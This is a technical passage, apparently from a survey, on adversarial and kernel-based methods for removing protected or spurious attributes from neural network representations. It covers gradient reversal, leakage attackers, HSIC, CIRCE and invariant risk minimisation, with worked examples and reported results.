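| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance for sentiment and race, but only about a sixth of it for gender. On balanced data, an accuracy of 63.1% implies at least 0.05 bits of information about B, which is small but not zero. In the sentiment task, the attacker was more accurate on messages not used in the adversarial training (59.7%) than on those that were.

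A fresh attacker probably succeeds where the adversary failed because the encoder changes the features whenever the adversary finds a pattern, which leaves the adversary always slightly out of date. The fresh attacker can train for as long as it needs on fixed features. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting, in which the encoder and adversary remove the protected attribute only from the training messages. They trained attackers on 90% of those messages, and the attackers still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy on the remaining 10%.

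If so, a larger adversary would not necessarily help, and the results were mixed. In a version of the sentiment task with an 80/20 correlation between label and race, the attacker reached 60.6% accuracy after training against the standard adversary, and between 63.8% and 69.4% after training against larger ones. Using five adversaries with different starting weights worked better, reducing the attacker's accuracy to 58.6% on this version and 54.8% on the balanced data. With ten adversaries, the main network could not learn its task.

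Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, found the same pattern in a different task. In language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On a standard dataset, a model that sees only the hypothesis is right about 69% of the time, because words such as "nobody" are more common in contradictions. Always giving the most common answer would be right 34% of the time. Belinkov and colleagues had no separate variable B for these wording patterns, so their adversary predicted the label from the hypothesis features.

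The adversary did badly, as intended, and the main model lost almost no accuracy. But a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis features performed nearly as well as the hypothesis-only model. Even with features from an encoder with random weights, a classifier reached 63.26% accuracy, probably because the pre-trained word vectors, which stayed fixed throughout, already carry most of the information. An adversary that can only change the layers above such vectors has to remove information that would pass through those layers even if they were untrained.

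Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, trained models that answer questions about images against the same kind of adversary, which tried to answer from the question alone. Their test set reverses answer patterns found in the training data, such as the answer "no" to about 90% of questions beginning "Is there a". Adversarial training raised accuracy on this test set from 37.87% to 45.69%, but lowered it from 65.79% to 46.94% on questions distributed like the training data.

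The experiment did not include a fresh attacker, so it does not measure leakage, but it does show that a better test score is weak evidence of less leakage. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 42.58% to 77.64% on the reversed test and fell from 86.98% to 65.32% on the ordinary one. A model that had learned to answer against the usual preference would also produce this pattern, while still using the wording of the question. On questions with more varied answers, the model also lost information it needed. In one example, it answered "beach" when asked which animal was in the picture.

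### An adversary that is too good

Training a weak adversary for longer can strengthen it, but can also remove the gradient from which the encoder learns. Suppose the adversary assigns probability q to the true value of B. Its cross-entropy is −ln q, and the derivative with respect to its logit (the output before conversion to a probability) is −(1 − q). The size of this derivative falls from 0.5 at q = 0.5 to 0.001 at q = 0.999. Gradient reversal changes only the sign, so the encoder gets almost no signal when its features reveal B most clearly.

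The adversary's weights also scale the gradient. Let R be a single number, +1 for red and −1 for green, and let the adversary's logit be wR. The gradient that reaches R then has size

w / (1 + exp(w))

The gradient that the encoder receives from the adversary is zero when w, the adversary's weight on R, is zero, because the adversary's prediction then doesn't depend on R. The gradient's size peaks at about 0.28, when the adversary is 78% confident, and falls to 0.007 when it is 99.9% confident.

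The theory requires an optimal adversary, since only then does the loss equal H(B|R) or H(B|R,Y). But even an optimal adversary may provide no gradient, because the entropy itself can be flat. If red and green digits occupy separate regions of the feature space, moving the regions slightly closer together does not change the information about colour as long as they remain separate. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove the corresponding result for image generators. When real and generated images do not overlap, or lie on surfaces of low dimension, the optimal discriminator is perfect and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They also held a generator fixed and trained a discriminator from scratch, and the gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps.

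Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, replied by replacing the adversary with an estimator of mutual information. A network T assigns a score to each pair of a representation and a value of B. It learns to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs made by shuffling B among the examples:

I(R;B) ≥ max over T: E_real[T(r,b)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(r,b)]

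For digits, they trained T for 80 steps before each step of the main network. They argue that T, unlike a discriminator, can train to convergence without its gradient vanishing, because it does not compete with the encoder.

The argument is not fully convincing. The main network still minimises what T maximises, so this is also a minimax game. If the features separate the values of B completely, I(R;B) equals H(B) and stays there under small changes, so even an exact estimator would have no gradient. The formula is also a lower bound, so a low estimate may only mean that T is poor. The penalty is the unconditional I(R;B), which conflicts with the task whenever B and Y are correlated.

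The method's results are stronger than the argument for it. Ragonesi and colleagues trained on MNIST digits whose colours varied around a typical colour for each class, and tested on randomly coloured digits. With the smallest variation, accuracy was 47.6% for ordinary training, 81.8% for an earlier adversarial method and 86.4% for theirs. With the largest, the figures were 87.0%, 95.5% and 98.2%. They took the adversarial figures from the earlier publication, which doesn't report the spread between runs. On photographs of faces, where the task was to predict gender and B was age, the two methods performed about equally. Ragonesi and colleagues also chose λ without unbiased validation data, which is a practical advantage. They took the largest value at which the network still fitted its training set and the estimated information fell.

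In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) replaced the adversarial game with a single objective that they could optimise directly. They call adversarial training unnecessary and sometimes counter-productive.

### An adversary that is confidently wrong

In the earlier example, the feature is +1 for red and −1 for green. Suppose the adversary assigns 99.9% probability to the correct colour. If the encoder swaps the signs before the adversary can adjust, the adversary assigns only 0.1% to the correct colour and its loss rises to 9.97 bits. Its loss would have been 0.469 bits if it had ignored R and used only the label. The swap therefore scores very well on the measure that the encoder maximises, but a new classifier could still read the colour from the swapped signs without error.

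Gradient descent can produce such a swap gradually. While the adversary is not being updated, its loss keeps rising as the feature moves from +1 through 0 to −1, so nothing stops the encoder at 0, where the information would be gone. A common fix for vanishing gradients makes the swap more likely. For image generators, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed minimising −log D(G(z)), which rewards the generator when the discriminator gives the wrong answer. With a two-valued B, the equivalent loss for the encoder would be −ln(1 − q). Its gradient is large when q is near 1, but its minimum is at q = 0. According to the survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), the alternative loss eases the vanishing gradient in image generation but makes training less stable and more prone to oscillation.

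A loss above H(B|Y) is therefore a warning. By the identity at the start of this section, the gap is then larger than the information left in R, so the adversary would do better by ignoring R. Accuracy well below chance is a warning for the same reason, so Elazar and Goldberg count an attacker with 43% accuracy as just as informative as one with 57%.

With a continuous B the problem is worse. Adversaries for quantities such as age usually minimise the squared error of their predictions, and the encoder can increase this error without limit by shifting every prediction. If the adversary predicts each person's age correctly plus 100 years, its squared error is 10,000, but anyone can subtract the 100. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, therefore replaced the squared error with a correlation loss. The adversary maximises,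 and the encoder minimises,

corr²(B, B̂)

where B̂ is the adversary's prediction and corr is the ordinary linear correlation across a batch of examples. The value lies between 0 and 1. Shifting all the predictions leaves it unchanged, and so does reversing their sign, so neither trick helps the encoder.

Linear correlation is a stronger measure here than it seems, because the adversary may be any non-linear function of R. Adeli and colleagues prove that B has zero covariance with every function of R exactly when the average of B is the same for all values of R. The harder direction, from zero covariance to a constant average, follows from choosing the function E[B|R], the best prediction of B from R. Its covariance with B equals its own variance, which is zero only if the prediction is constant.

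This property, mean independence, is weaker than independence. Suppose B is 0 whenever R = 0, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability whenever R = 1. The average of B is 0 in both cases, yet if the two values of R are equally common, R reveals one bit about B. For a two-valued B, the two properties are equivalent because the average determines the whole distribution. The theorem also quantifies over every function, so it still requires a perfect adversary. The correlation loss stops the encoder from benefiting when the adversary is wrong in these particular ways, but it does not strengthen a weak adversary.

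When B is related to the label, Adeli and colleagues compute the correlation within a class, so the target becomes mean independence given the label. They tested this on brain scans of 122 patients with HIV and 223 healthy people, who were on average six years younger. They applied the penalty only to the healthy group because HIV may change how the brain ages. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, was 71.6% without a penalty, 64.8% with a squared-error adversary and 74.2% with the correlation loss. They measured the remaining dependence on age with squared distance correlation, which involves no adversary and is zero only under full independence. It was 0.21 without a penalty, 0.22 with the squared-error adversary and 0.05 with the correlation loss, so the squared-error adversary did not reduce the measured dependence.

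The task in a second experiment was to predict gender from 1,253 photographs of faces, with skin shade as B. Dependence fell from 0.17 to 0.12 with one pre-trained network and from 0.29 to 0.23 with another. Accuracy improved in both cases, but most of the dependence remained.

In Adeli and colleagues' artificial dataset, the permitted feature is uniform between 1 and 4 in one group and between 3 and 6 in the other. The ranges overlap for a third of each group, so a classifier using only this feature can be right at most 83.3% of the time. Adeli and colleagues give the maximum as 90% and treat their network's training accuracy of nearly 90% as evidence that it ignored the forbidden feature. But the network must have used the forbidden feature to some extent, unless it had memorised some of its 1,024 training images.

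### Games that circle or diverge

Even with well-matched players, gradient steps may not reach a solution. In one simple game, one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players move continuously along their gradients, they circle it forever. If they take simultaneous steps with learning rate η, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from the solution as when they started.

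Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analyse the game of Ganin and Lempitsky in this way, with the label predictor, the feature extractor and the domain classifier as three players. Near an equilibrium, the combined motion is governed by a matrix whose eigenvalues have the form a + ib, where a negative a means movement towards the equilibrium and b measures rotation around it. In ordinary training the matrix is symmetric and b is zero. Gradient reversal makes it asymmetric. When rotation dominates, they find that gradient descent is stable only if

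η < −2a / (b² − a²)

for every such eigenvalue. In their example, a = −3 and b is about 99. The formula gives a maximum learning rate of about 0.0006 (they print 0.0062, which looks like a slip). The players would reach the equilibrium if they moved continuously, so it is the size of the steps that causes the divergence.

Their remedy is a more accurate step. If v(w) is the combined gradient of the players at weights w, they calculate where an ordinary step would lead, evaluate the gradient there as well, and move along the average of the two:

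w ← w − (η/2) · [v(w) + v(w − ηv(w))]

This is a second-order Runge–Kutta method, and each step took less than twice as long in Acuna and colleagues' implementation. In a transfer from computer-generated to real images, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a newer adversarial method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, and the number of steps taken to reach it fell from 29,500 to 10,500. The analysis assumes that training starts near an equilibrium. The experiments measured accuracy, not leakage, so they show faster and better transfer but do not show how much domain information a fresh attacker could recover.

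Grand and Belinkov had reported this instability earlier, finding that many runs diverged when the penalty weight exceeded 1. On the second version of their dataset, the adversary at first reduced test accuracy from 38.80% to 36.33%. Training without it for 2,000 steps and then strengthening it over the next 4,000 raised accuracy to 42.33%. A similar delay did not help on the first version, where the bias is stronger, perhaps because the model had already learned the shortcut.

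*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is a Google case study of a classifier that flags items for breaking a product policy. The classifier wrongly flagged acceptable items from one group of users 1.44 times as often as those from everyone else. Training with an adversary that saw only acceptable items reduced the ratio to 1.04, but Beutel and colleagues found such training "sometimes unstable and difficult to reliably train well". They then removed the adversary and penalised the absolute correlation between the prediction and group membership, again among acceptable items. The ratio was 1.05 and training was more stable, though they give no measurements of stability. Unlike the loss of Adeli and colleagues, this penalty applies only to the prediction, not to R.

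### What a probe actually reads

Adversaries and attackers are both probes, classifiers that predict B from R. A probe's accuracy is informative about B's own features only if the probe uses them. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that it may not, and that a probe can use features of the label even when B's features are enough for perfect accuracy.

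The reason is that a probe trained to predict colour can sometimes widen its margin by also using shape. Suppose each digit has two features, shape and colour, and the probe is the straight line that leaves the widest margin between red and green. (Logistic regression on separable data approaches this line under mild conditions.) Let the red digits lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and the green ones at (−1, −1) and (1, −3), with shape first. A probe using colour alone and a probe using the sum of shape and colour both make no errors, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of √2, so training favours the second. Adding shape widens the margin because shape agrees with colour at the points closest to the colour-only boundary, which set that probe's margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that whenever the label's features separate the closest points in this way, the widest-margin probe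 gives those features some weight.

An encoder trained to defeat such a probe can damage the features of the label and keep some of those of B. In a linear version of the game, Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder can still use B while giving the adversary the same accuracy as a clean encoder and having a wider margin on the main task. Under further assumptions, it also has a lower combined loss than the clean encoder, so the objective favours it.

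They tested this on real text with a score that compares a classifier's accuracy on the examples where B and Y disagree to that of a clean classifier. In language inference, with negation words as B, adversarial training lowered reliance on B but left it well above zero. On two Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. When they started from a classifier that did not use negation, adversarial training made it start using negation after a few iterations.

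The adversary's accuracy did not indicate a problem. It settled near the share of examples in which B and Y agree. That is the expected accuracy if R contains only the label, but a representation containing B can also produce it. This ambiguity arises partly because the adversary did not receive Y, and the proof about encoders does not cover adversaries that receive Y.

Kumar and colleagues also object to Elazar and Goldberg's criterion, because a feature may be present in R without the classifier using it. The objection holds for a single deployed classifier, but not for a representation that others will build on, as in Madras and colleagues' setting.

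### Testing conditional independence

Testing statistically whether R ⊥ B | Y holds does not avoid these difficulties in general. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no generally useful test exists when Y is continuous, such as a price or a blood pressure. If a test raises a false alarm with probability at most α for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, then it also raises an alarm with probability at most α for every distribution in which conditional independence fails, whatever the sample size. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random with probability α.

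A continuous label almost never takes the same value twice, so there are no groups of examples with equal Y to compare. B might also be an intricate function of Y that depends on Y's distant decimal places. R would then add no information about B once Y is known, yet a finite sample could look just like one in which R and B are dependent given Y. A test can only work by assuming that B is not such a function. Shah and Peters propose a test for single-number variables that predicts each one from the conditioning variable and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It is valid if the predictions are accurate enough, which the user has to judge from knowledge of the problem.

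The theorem does not apply when labels are discrete, and one can test independence separately within each class. For the coloured digits, one can train an attacker on one part of the data and record its accuracy on another. One can then shuffle the colours among the test images of each class many times, recording the accuracy after each shuffle. If R ⊥ B | Y holds, the true colours are statistically equivalent to another random shuffle, so an accuracy higher than 95% of the shuffled ones is evidence of dependence, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. An accuracy in the middle of the shuffled range is much weaker evidence of independence.

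## Solving the inner problem exactly, 2019 to 2022

An adversary that lags behind the main network makes the loss and its gradient misleading. From about 2019, several groups looked for objectives whose inner problem they could solve exactly, or replace with a condition that its solution must satisfy. The best adversary is then a function of the main network's weights, so it changes with them. Whether the gradient has to account for that change depends on the objectives that the adversary and the main network optimise.

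### When the gradient can ignore the inner solution

Let F(θ,φ) be an objective that the main network's weights θ minimise and the adversary's weights φ maximise. Let φ\*(θ) be the best adversary for a given θ, and V(θ) = F(θ,φ\*(θ)) the resulting value. By the chain rule,

dV/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ)

At the best adversary, ∂F/∂φ is zero, because otherwise a small change in φ would raise F. The second term therefore disappears, and by the envelope theorem you can compute the gradient as if the adversary were fixed. Danskin's theorem extends this to cases where several adversaries are equally good. V can then have a kink, and its slope in any direction is the largest slope that any of those adversaries gives.

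The theorem justifies gradient reversal, which does not differentiate through the adversary's training, only when the adversary is optimal and both players share one objective. If the inner problem minimises one loss and the main network another, ∂F/∂φ is generally not zero at the inner solution. The problem is then bilevel, and the gradient depends on dφ\*/dθ.

Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*, collect formulas for this derivative. Let w\*(θ) be the value of w that minimises an inner loss f(θ,w). At the minimum ∂f/∂w = 0, and this stays true as θ changes, so its total derivative with respect to θ is also zero:

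∂²f/∂θ∂w + (∂²f/∂w²)(dw\*/dθ) = 0

Solving for the derivative gives

dw\*/dθ = −(∂²f/∂w²)⁻¹ (∂²f/∂θ∂w)

When w is a vector, the second derivative ∂²f/∂w² is a matrix, the Hessian, and the formula needs its inverse.

A small ridge regression shows both cases. The main model multiplies an input x by θ, and a classifier multiplies the result by w. There are two training examples, x = 1 and x = 2, both with target 1, and a ridge penalty of ½w²:

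f(θ,w) = ½(θw − 1)² + ½(2θw − 1)² + ½w²

At θ = 1 this is 3w² − 3w + 1, which is lowest at w\* = 0.5, where f = 0.25. If the outer objective is f itself, the envelope theorem applies, so differentiating with respect to θ while holding w at 0.5 gives the correct slope of V, −0.25. The inner solution has to be accurate, though. At w = 0.6 the inner loss is only slightly higher, 0.28, but the same calculation gives a gradient of 0.

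The outer loss is half the squared error on a new example with x = 2 and target 0, which is 2θ²w². With w held fixed, its derivative in θ is 1. The classifier also changes with θ. The second derivative of f in w is 6 and the mixed derivative is 2, so dw\*/dθ = −1/3. The outer loss has derivative 2 in w, so this change contributes 2 × (−1/3), and the true derivative is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Ignoring the classifier's dependence on θ makes the gradient three times too large. Without the ridge penalty, w\* = 0.6/θ, so the classifier cancels any rescaling of the feature and the true derivative is zero, while holding w fixed gives 1.44.

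The main computational burden is the Hessian, which has a million entries for a classifier with 1,000 weights. Gould and colleagues point out that one inversion is enough for all the outer parameters, but it must be repeated after each update. The formula holds at any stationary point, including maxima, so it can't be used to check whether the solver has found the best solution or only a local one. The mixed capacity ensembles that Clark and colleagues proposed in 2020 use classifiers defined by an argmin of this kind. Gould and colleagues also list two ways to avoid implicit differentiation: find a closed-form inner solution, or replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions. Kernel measures of dependence use the first method, and invariant risk minimisation uses the second.

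### Kernel measures of dependence

R and B are independent exactly when the covariance between g(R) and h(B) is zero for every pair of functions g and h. One could search for the pair with the largest covariance, as an adversary does. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead adds up the squared covariances over a whole basis of functions. A kernel, which is a function k(r,r′) that measures how similar two values are, determines that basis. For a batch of m examples, the sum is approximately

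HSIC ≈ 1/(m−1)² · Σ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

where K holds the similarities between representations, L holds those between values of B, and the tildes mean that row and column averages have been subtracted. HSIC is large when examples with similar representations also tend to have similar values of B. With Gaussian kernels, its true value is zero only under independence.

There is still an adversary in this formula, but nobody has to train it. The square root of HSIC is the largest value of

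E_real[T(r,b)] − E_shuffled[T(r,b)]

over all scoring functions T of bounded size in the kernel's function space. Ragonesi and colleagues trained a network T on a similar contest between real and shuffled pairs. Here the best T has a closed form.

Plain HSIC can be computed on the two-colour digits with a kernel that is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise. If R = Y, the four combinations of class and colour have frequencies of 0.45 or 0.05, compared with 0.25 under independence. Each difference is ±0.2, and the squares add up to an HSIC of 0.16. Plain HSIC therefore penalises the perfect colour-blind classifier, just as I(R;B) does.

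HSIC is 0.25 for R = B and 0.205 for R = (Y,B), although both reveal the colour completely, so it does not measure the amount of information R contains about colour. It also depends on the scale of R. Suppose R is +1 for red and −1 for green, and the kernel on R is Gaussian with width 1. Shrinking the feature to ±0.1 reduces HSIC by a factor of about 44, yet a new classifier can still predict the colour from it without error. Setting the kernel width to the median distance between features prevents shrinking from lowering HSIC, provided that the width is updated during training.

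Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, use HSIC where nobody has labelled B. Image classifiers often rely on texture, for example, but it is hard to list all textures. Their method, ReBias, therefore trains a second network g that can hardly learn anything else, because it sees only small patches of the image. The main network f then learns to differ from it:

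min over f: L(f) + λ · max over g: [HSIC(f,g) − λ_g L(g)]

L is the classification loss. The term −λ_g L(g) trains g to do the task well, so that it picks up the shortcut. Because f's objective includes the whole bracket, this is a true minimax game, and the envelope theorem would apply at the best g. In practice, Bahng and colleagues alternate updates of f and g, so only the measure of dependence is in closed form.

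They tested ReBias on ten digits with ten background colours, then on test images with random colours:

| Training images with their digit's usual colour | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ReBias |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% |

The gain is large in the second row and absent in the last. Accuracy on photographs in nine categories rose from 90.8% to 91.9%, and accuracy on images chosen because standard classifiers misclassify them rose from 24.9% to 29.6%. For recognising actions in videos, g took single frames as input, without motion. Accuracy on videos of mime artists, who perform without the usual scenery, rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

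ReBias penalises unconditional dependence between f's features and g's. Two accurate classifiers cannot have independent features, because both predict the label. On digits with the usual colours, ReBias and a colour-only network were both right almost every time, so their outputs were strongly dependent. The penalty evidently helped without coming close to its stated goal. Bahng and colleagues offer a weaker interpretation, in which the penalty makes f and g ignore different things. For linear functions of normally distributed inputs with equal variances and no correlations, independence means that the two weight vectors are at right angles. ReBias also requires a second network, g, and someone has to judge how to design it. The penalty misses any shortcut that g cannot represent, and it may remove useful signal from f that g does represent.

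Galstyan and colleagues based their conditional penalty on the identity

I(R;B|Y) = I(B;{R,Y}) − I(B;Y)

in which the last term is a constant of the data. They then replaced I(B;{R,Y}) with HSIC between B and the pair [R,Y]. With most settings the gain in accuracy did not last, because the network later began to rely on the training colours. The substitution is also shaky in theory, because HSIC has no such identity. With the simple kernel above, R = Y gets a penalty of 0.16. A representation consisting of the colour and a random coin flip gets 0.103, although it gives the colour away.

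Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, derive a kernel measure that does vanish exactly under R ⊥ B | Y. They call it CIRCE, for conditional independence regression covariance. It is meant for continuous labels, where one cannot simply compute HSIC within each class. They start from a result that Daudin published in 1980: R ⊥ B | Y holds exactly when

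E[g(R) · (h(B,Y) − E[h(B,Y)|Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. To see why, let h be a product h₁(B)h₂(Y). The left-hand side is then the average of h₂(Y) times the covariance of g(R) and h₁(B) at that value of Y. Since h₂ can concentrate on any range of Y, the average is always zero only if the covariance is zero at almost every Y.

Only h has to be corrected for Y. This matters in practice because h does not involve R, so the correction stays the same while the network trains. Pogodin and colleagues fit one ridge regression in advance, on held-out data, which predicts the kernel features of B from Y. For each batch of n examples they then compute

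CIRCE ≈ 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ K_R(i,j) K_Y(i,j) K̃_B(i,j)

where K_R and K_Y are similarities and K̃_B compares what the regression left unexplained about B in examples i and j. An earlier conditional measure, HSCIC, needs three regressions, two of which have to be refitted on every small batch because they involve R.

The table compares the three measures on the two-colour digits, using the simple kernel and an exact regression.

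| Representation | HSIC(R,B) | HSIC(B,[R,Y]) | CIRCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = Y | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| R = B | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| R = (Y,B) | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| R = (B, coin flip) | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.008 |
| R constant | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |

CIRCE is zero exactly when conditional independence holds, but only if the regression is correct. If the regression predicted the usual colour with 80% probability instead of 90%, R = Y would get a penalty of 0.01 when it should get zero, and R = B would get 0.039. In the most favourable case that Pogodin and colleagues analyse, the regression's contribution to the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of held-out examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

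In one of their experiments, a network has to estimate the vertical position Y of a shape from an image that shows this position with some noise. The shape's horizontal position is Y plus a small multiple of B², where B is random and symmetric around zero, and it is often the more precise clue. B and B² are uncorrelated, so Shah and Peters's simpler test, which relies on correlated prediction errors, does not detect when a network relies on the horizontal position. CIRCE does detect this, because its kernel features include curved functions of B. CIRCE gave the lowest error once the link between the two positions was broken, followed by HSCIC. Its advantage over HSCIC was small when the task was to estimate camera angle from photographs of faces, with the direction of the light as B.

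On simple artificial data with one-dimensional variables, all three methods made the predictions almost insensitive to B, but they also raised the squared error on data like the training data from 0.0002 to about 0.2. CIRCE therefore needs less computation and is more reliable where the conditioning is hard, but it does not reduce the increase in error from giving up a strong shortcut.

### One classifier for every environment

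Invariant risk minimisation needs no record of B. Arjovsky and colleagues assume instead that the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries, in which the spurious correlation varies in strength. They look for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ L_e(w∘R) over R and w, subject to w ∈ argmin L_e(w̄∘R) for every environment e

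Here L_e is the loss in environment e, w∘R is the classifier w applied to the representation, and w̄ ranges over all classifiers. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the average of Y given R, so the constraint requires this average to be the same in every environment. With two classes, this is equivalent to Y ⊥ E | R, where E without brackets stands for the environment. This is the sufficiency condition with E in place of B. A colour-only representation fails it if colour predicts the label better in one environment than in another.

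The constraint contains an argmin for each environment, so the obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best classifier in each one. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this penalty fails because the best classifier cancels any rescaling of the representation, as the unpenalised classifier did above. In their example, X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is a noisy effect of Y. The representation is (X₁, cX₂), and the right solution is c = 0 with w = (1,0). In an environment where X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, the best weights are 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91/c on cX₂. Their squared distance from (1,0) is about 1.7 at c = 1 and over 8,000 at c = 0.01, then drops to 0 at c = 0, so gradient descent would move c away from the solution.

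They therefore penalise a violation of the optimality condition. In the final version, called IRMv1, the network outputs its prediction f(x) directly and a fixed weight w = 1 stands in for the classifier:

Σ [L_e(f) + λ · (∂L_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²]

IRMv1 has no inner problem to solve, and its only extra computation is one more derivative per environment. On coloured digits with reversed colours, it scored 66.9%, compared with 73.0% for the greyscale network and 17.1% for ordinary training.

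Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, qualify that result. They note that the original experiment chose the settings of IRMv1 partly by accuracy on the test environment. Their main objection concerns the relaxation. For squared error, the derivative is zero when

E[f(X)²] = E[f(X)·Y]

in each environment. This only checks that scaling all the predictions up or down by the same factor would not help. A predictor can pass while being too confident on some inputs and not confident enough on others.

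They reduce the coloured digits to two bits, shape and colour, and the label Y is ±1. Shape agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with Y 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's output when shape is +1, followed by its losses.

| Predictor | Output, colour agrees with shape | Output, colour disagrees | Loss, training (80%) | Loss, training (75%) | Loss, test (10%) |
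|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar relaxation | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relaxed solution relies on colour more than ordinary training does. It still passes the scaling test in both environments. In the 80% environment, both sides of the condition equal 0.698, but the best outputs are 0.95 when colour agrees and 0.38 when it disagrees. In the other environment, the best outputs are 0.93 and 0.50. The relaxed predictor passes because its output is too high in one colour case and too low in the other, and the two errors cancel.

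Adding more environments of the same kind would not help, because the relaxed solution stays the same as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each of them. Raising λ makes the result worse by moving it from the ordinary training solution towards the relaxed solution. With actual networks on coloured images, the harm was smaller, and IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

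Finite data cause a separate problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the exact scalar constraint gives the right answer and changed the agreement rates by half a percentage point or less, an amount that sampling error could produce. After that, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied the constraint. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

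The shortcut must also predict the class differently in different environments. Galstyan and colleagues expected the method to apply to a two-class version of their coloured digits, but when they ran the published code, it did no better than ordinary training. Each class had two colours of its own, and only the proportions differed between environments, so colour determined the class with certainty in all of them. Colour therefore satisfied the constraint, which would not have required even an exact solver to remove it.

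Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep the full constraint and use a game to satisfy it. Each environment has its own classifier, and the average of these classifiers makes the predictions. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the loss in its own environment. At an equilibrium, no adjustment to a single classifier lowers the loss in its environment. If sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, adjusting one classifier can turn the average into any allowed classifier. The average at equilibrium must therefore be optimal in every environment, as the original constraint requires.

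This removes the restriction to a scalar, and Ahuja and colleagues report similar or better accuracy than IRMv1 with much less variation between runs. The players have different losses, so the game is not minimax and the envelope theorem does not cover the choice of representation. In one variant, Ahuja and colleagues avoid that choice by using the raw input as R, and prove that this loses nothing if the representation would have been invertible. But here the representation needs to discard colour, which an invertible one cannot do.

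### A predictor that sees the environment

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, turn the same condition, Y ⊥ E | R, into a comparison of two losses. Their aim is to explain a text classifier by selecting a few words, the rationale, that suffice for its prediction. R is therefore the selected words. A generator g selects them, a predictor f_i infers the label from them, and another predictor f_e infers the label from the same words and the environment. If L_i and L_e are the predictors' losses, the game is

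min over g and f_i, max over f_e: L_i + λ · h(L_i − L_e)

where h is an increasing function, such as h(t) = t. Knowing the environment can only help the best predictor, and if it does help, the meaning of the selected words varies between environments.

The derivation follows the one for the adversary. With unlimited capacity and data, the lowest possible losses are L_i = H(Y|R) and L_e = H(Y|R,E). Their difference is

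H(Y|R) − H(Y|R,E) = I(Y;E|R)

With h(t) = t, the generator minimises H(Y|R) + λI(Y;E|R). All three players act on the same objective, so at the predictors' best responses the generator's gradient needs no derivative through either of them. But Chang and colleagues train with alternating steps, so the predictors can again fall short of their best responses. The measured gap between their losses equals I(Y;E|R) plus f_i's excess loss minus f_e's. It can therefore be too high or too low, whereas an attacker's leakage estimates can, on average, only be too low.

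The quantity can also be very small. In their illustration, a word feature X₂ matches the label 90% of the time, and the two environments differ only in how common the true cause of the label is (50% or 60%). With unlimited data, this difference is enough to expose X₂, as they say, but I(Y;E|X₂) is only about 0.0017 bits, and an error of that size in either loss would hide it.

The coloured digits with 25% label noise give a stronger but still weak signal. Suppose the two training environments are equally large and the network can read every shape. Using shape alone gives a loss of 0.811 bits and no gap. Adding colour lowers the loss to 0.511 bits and creates a gap of 0.012 bits, so the objective favours shape alone only if λ is above about 24.

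In their first experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to film reviews. The mark matched the sentiment 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, and the link was reversed in the test data. A standard method that selects the most predictive words chose the added mark in 78.24% of test reviews and classified 72.25% correctly. The invariant method never chose the mark and classified 87.05% correctly, but Chang and colleagues tuned it on validation data in which the mark did not predict sentiment.

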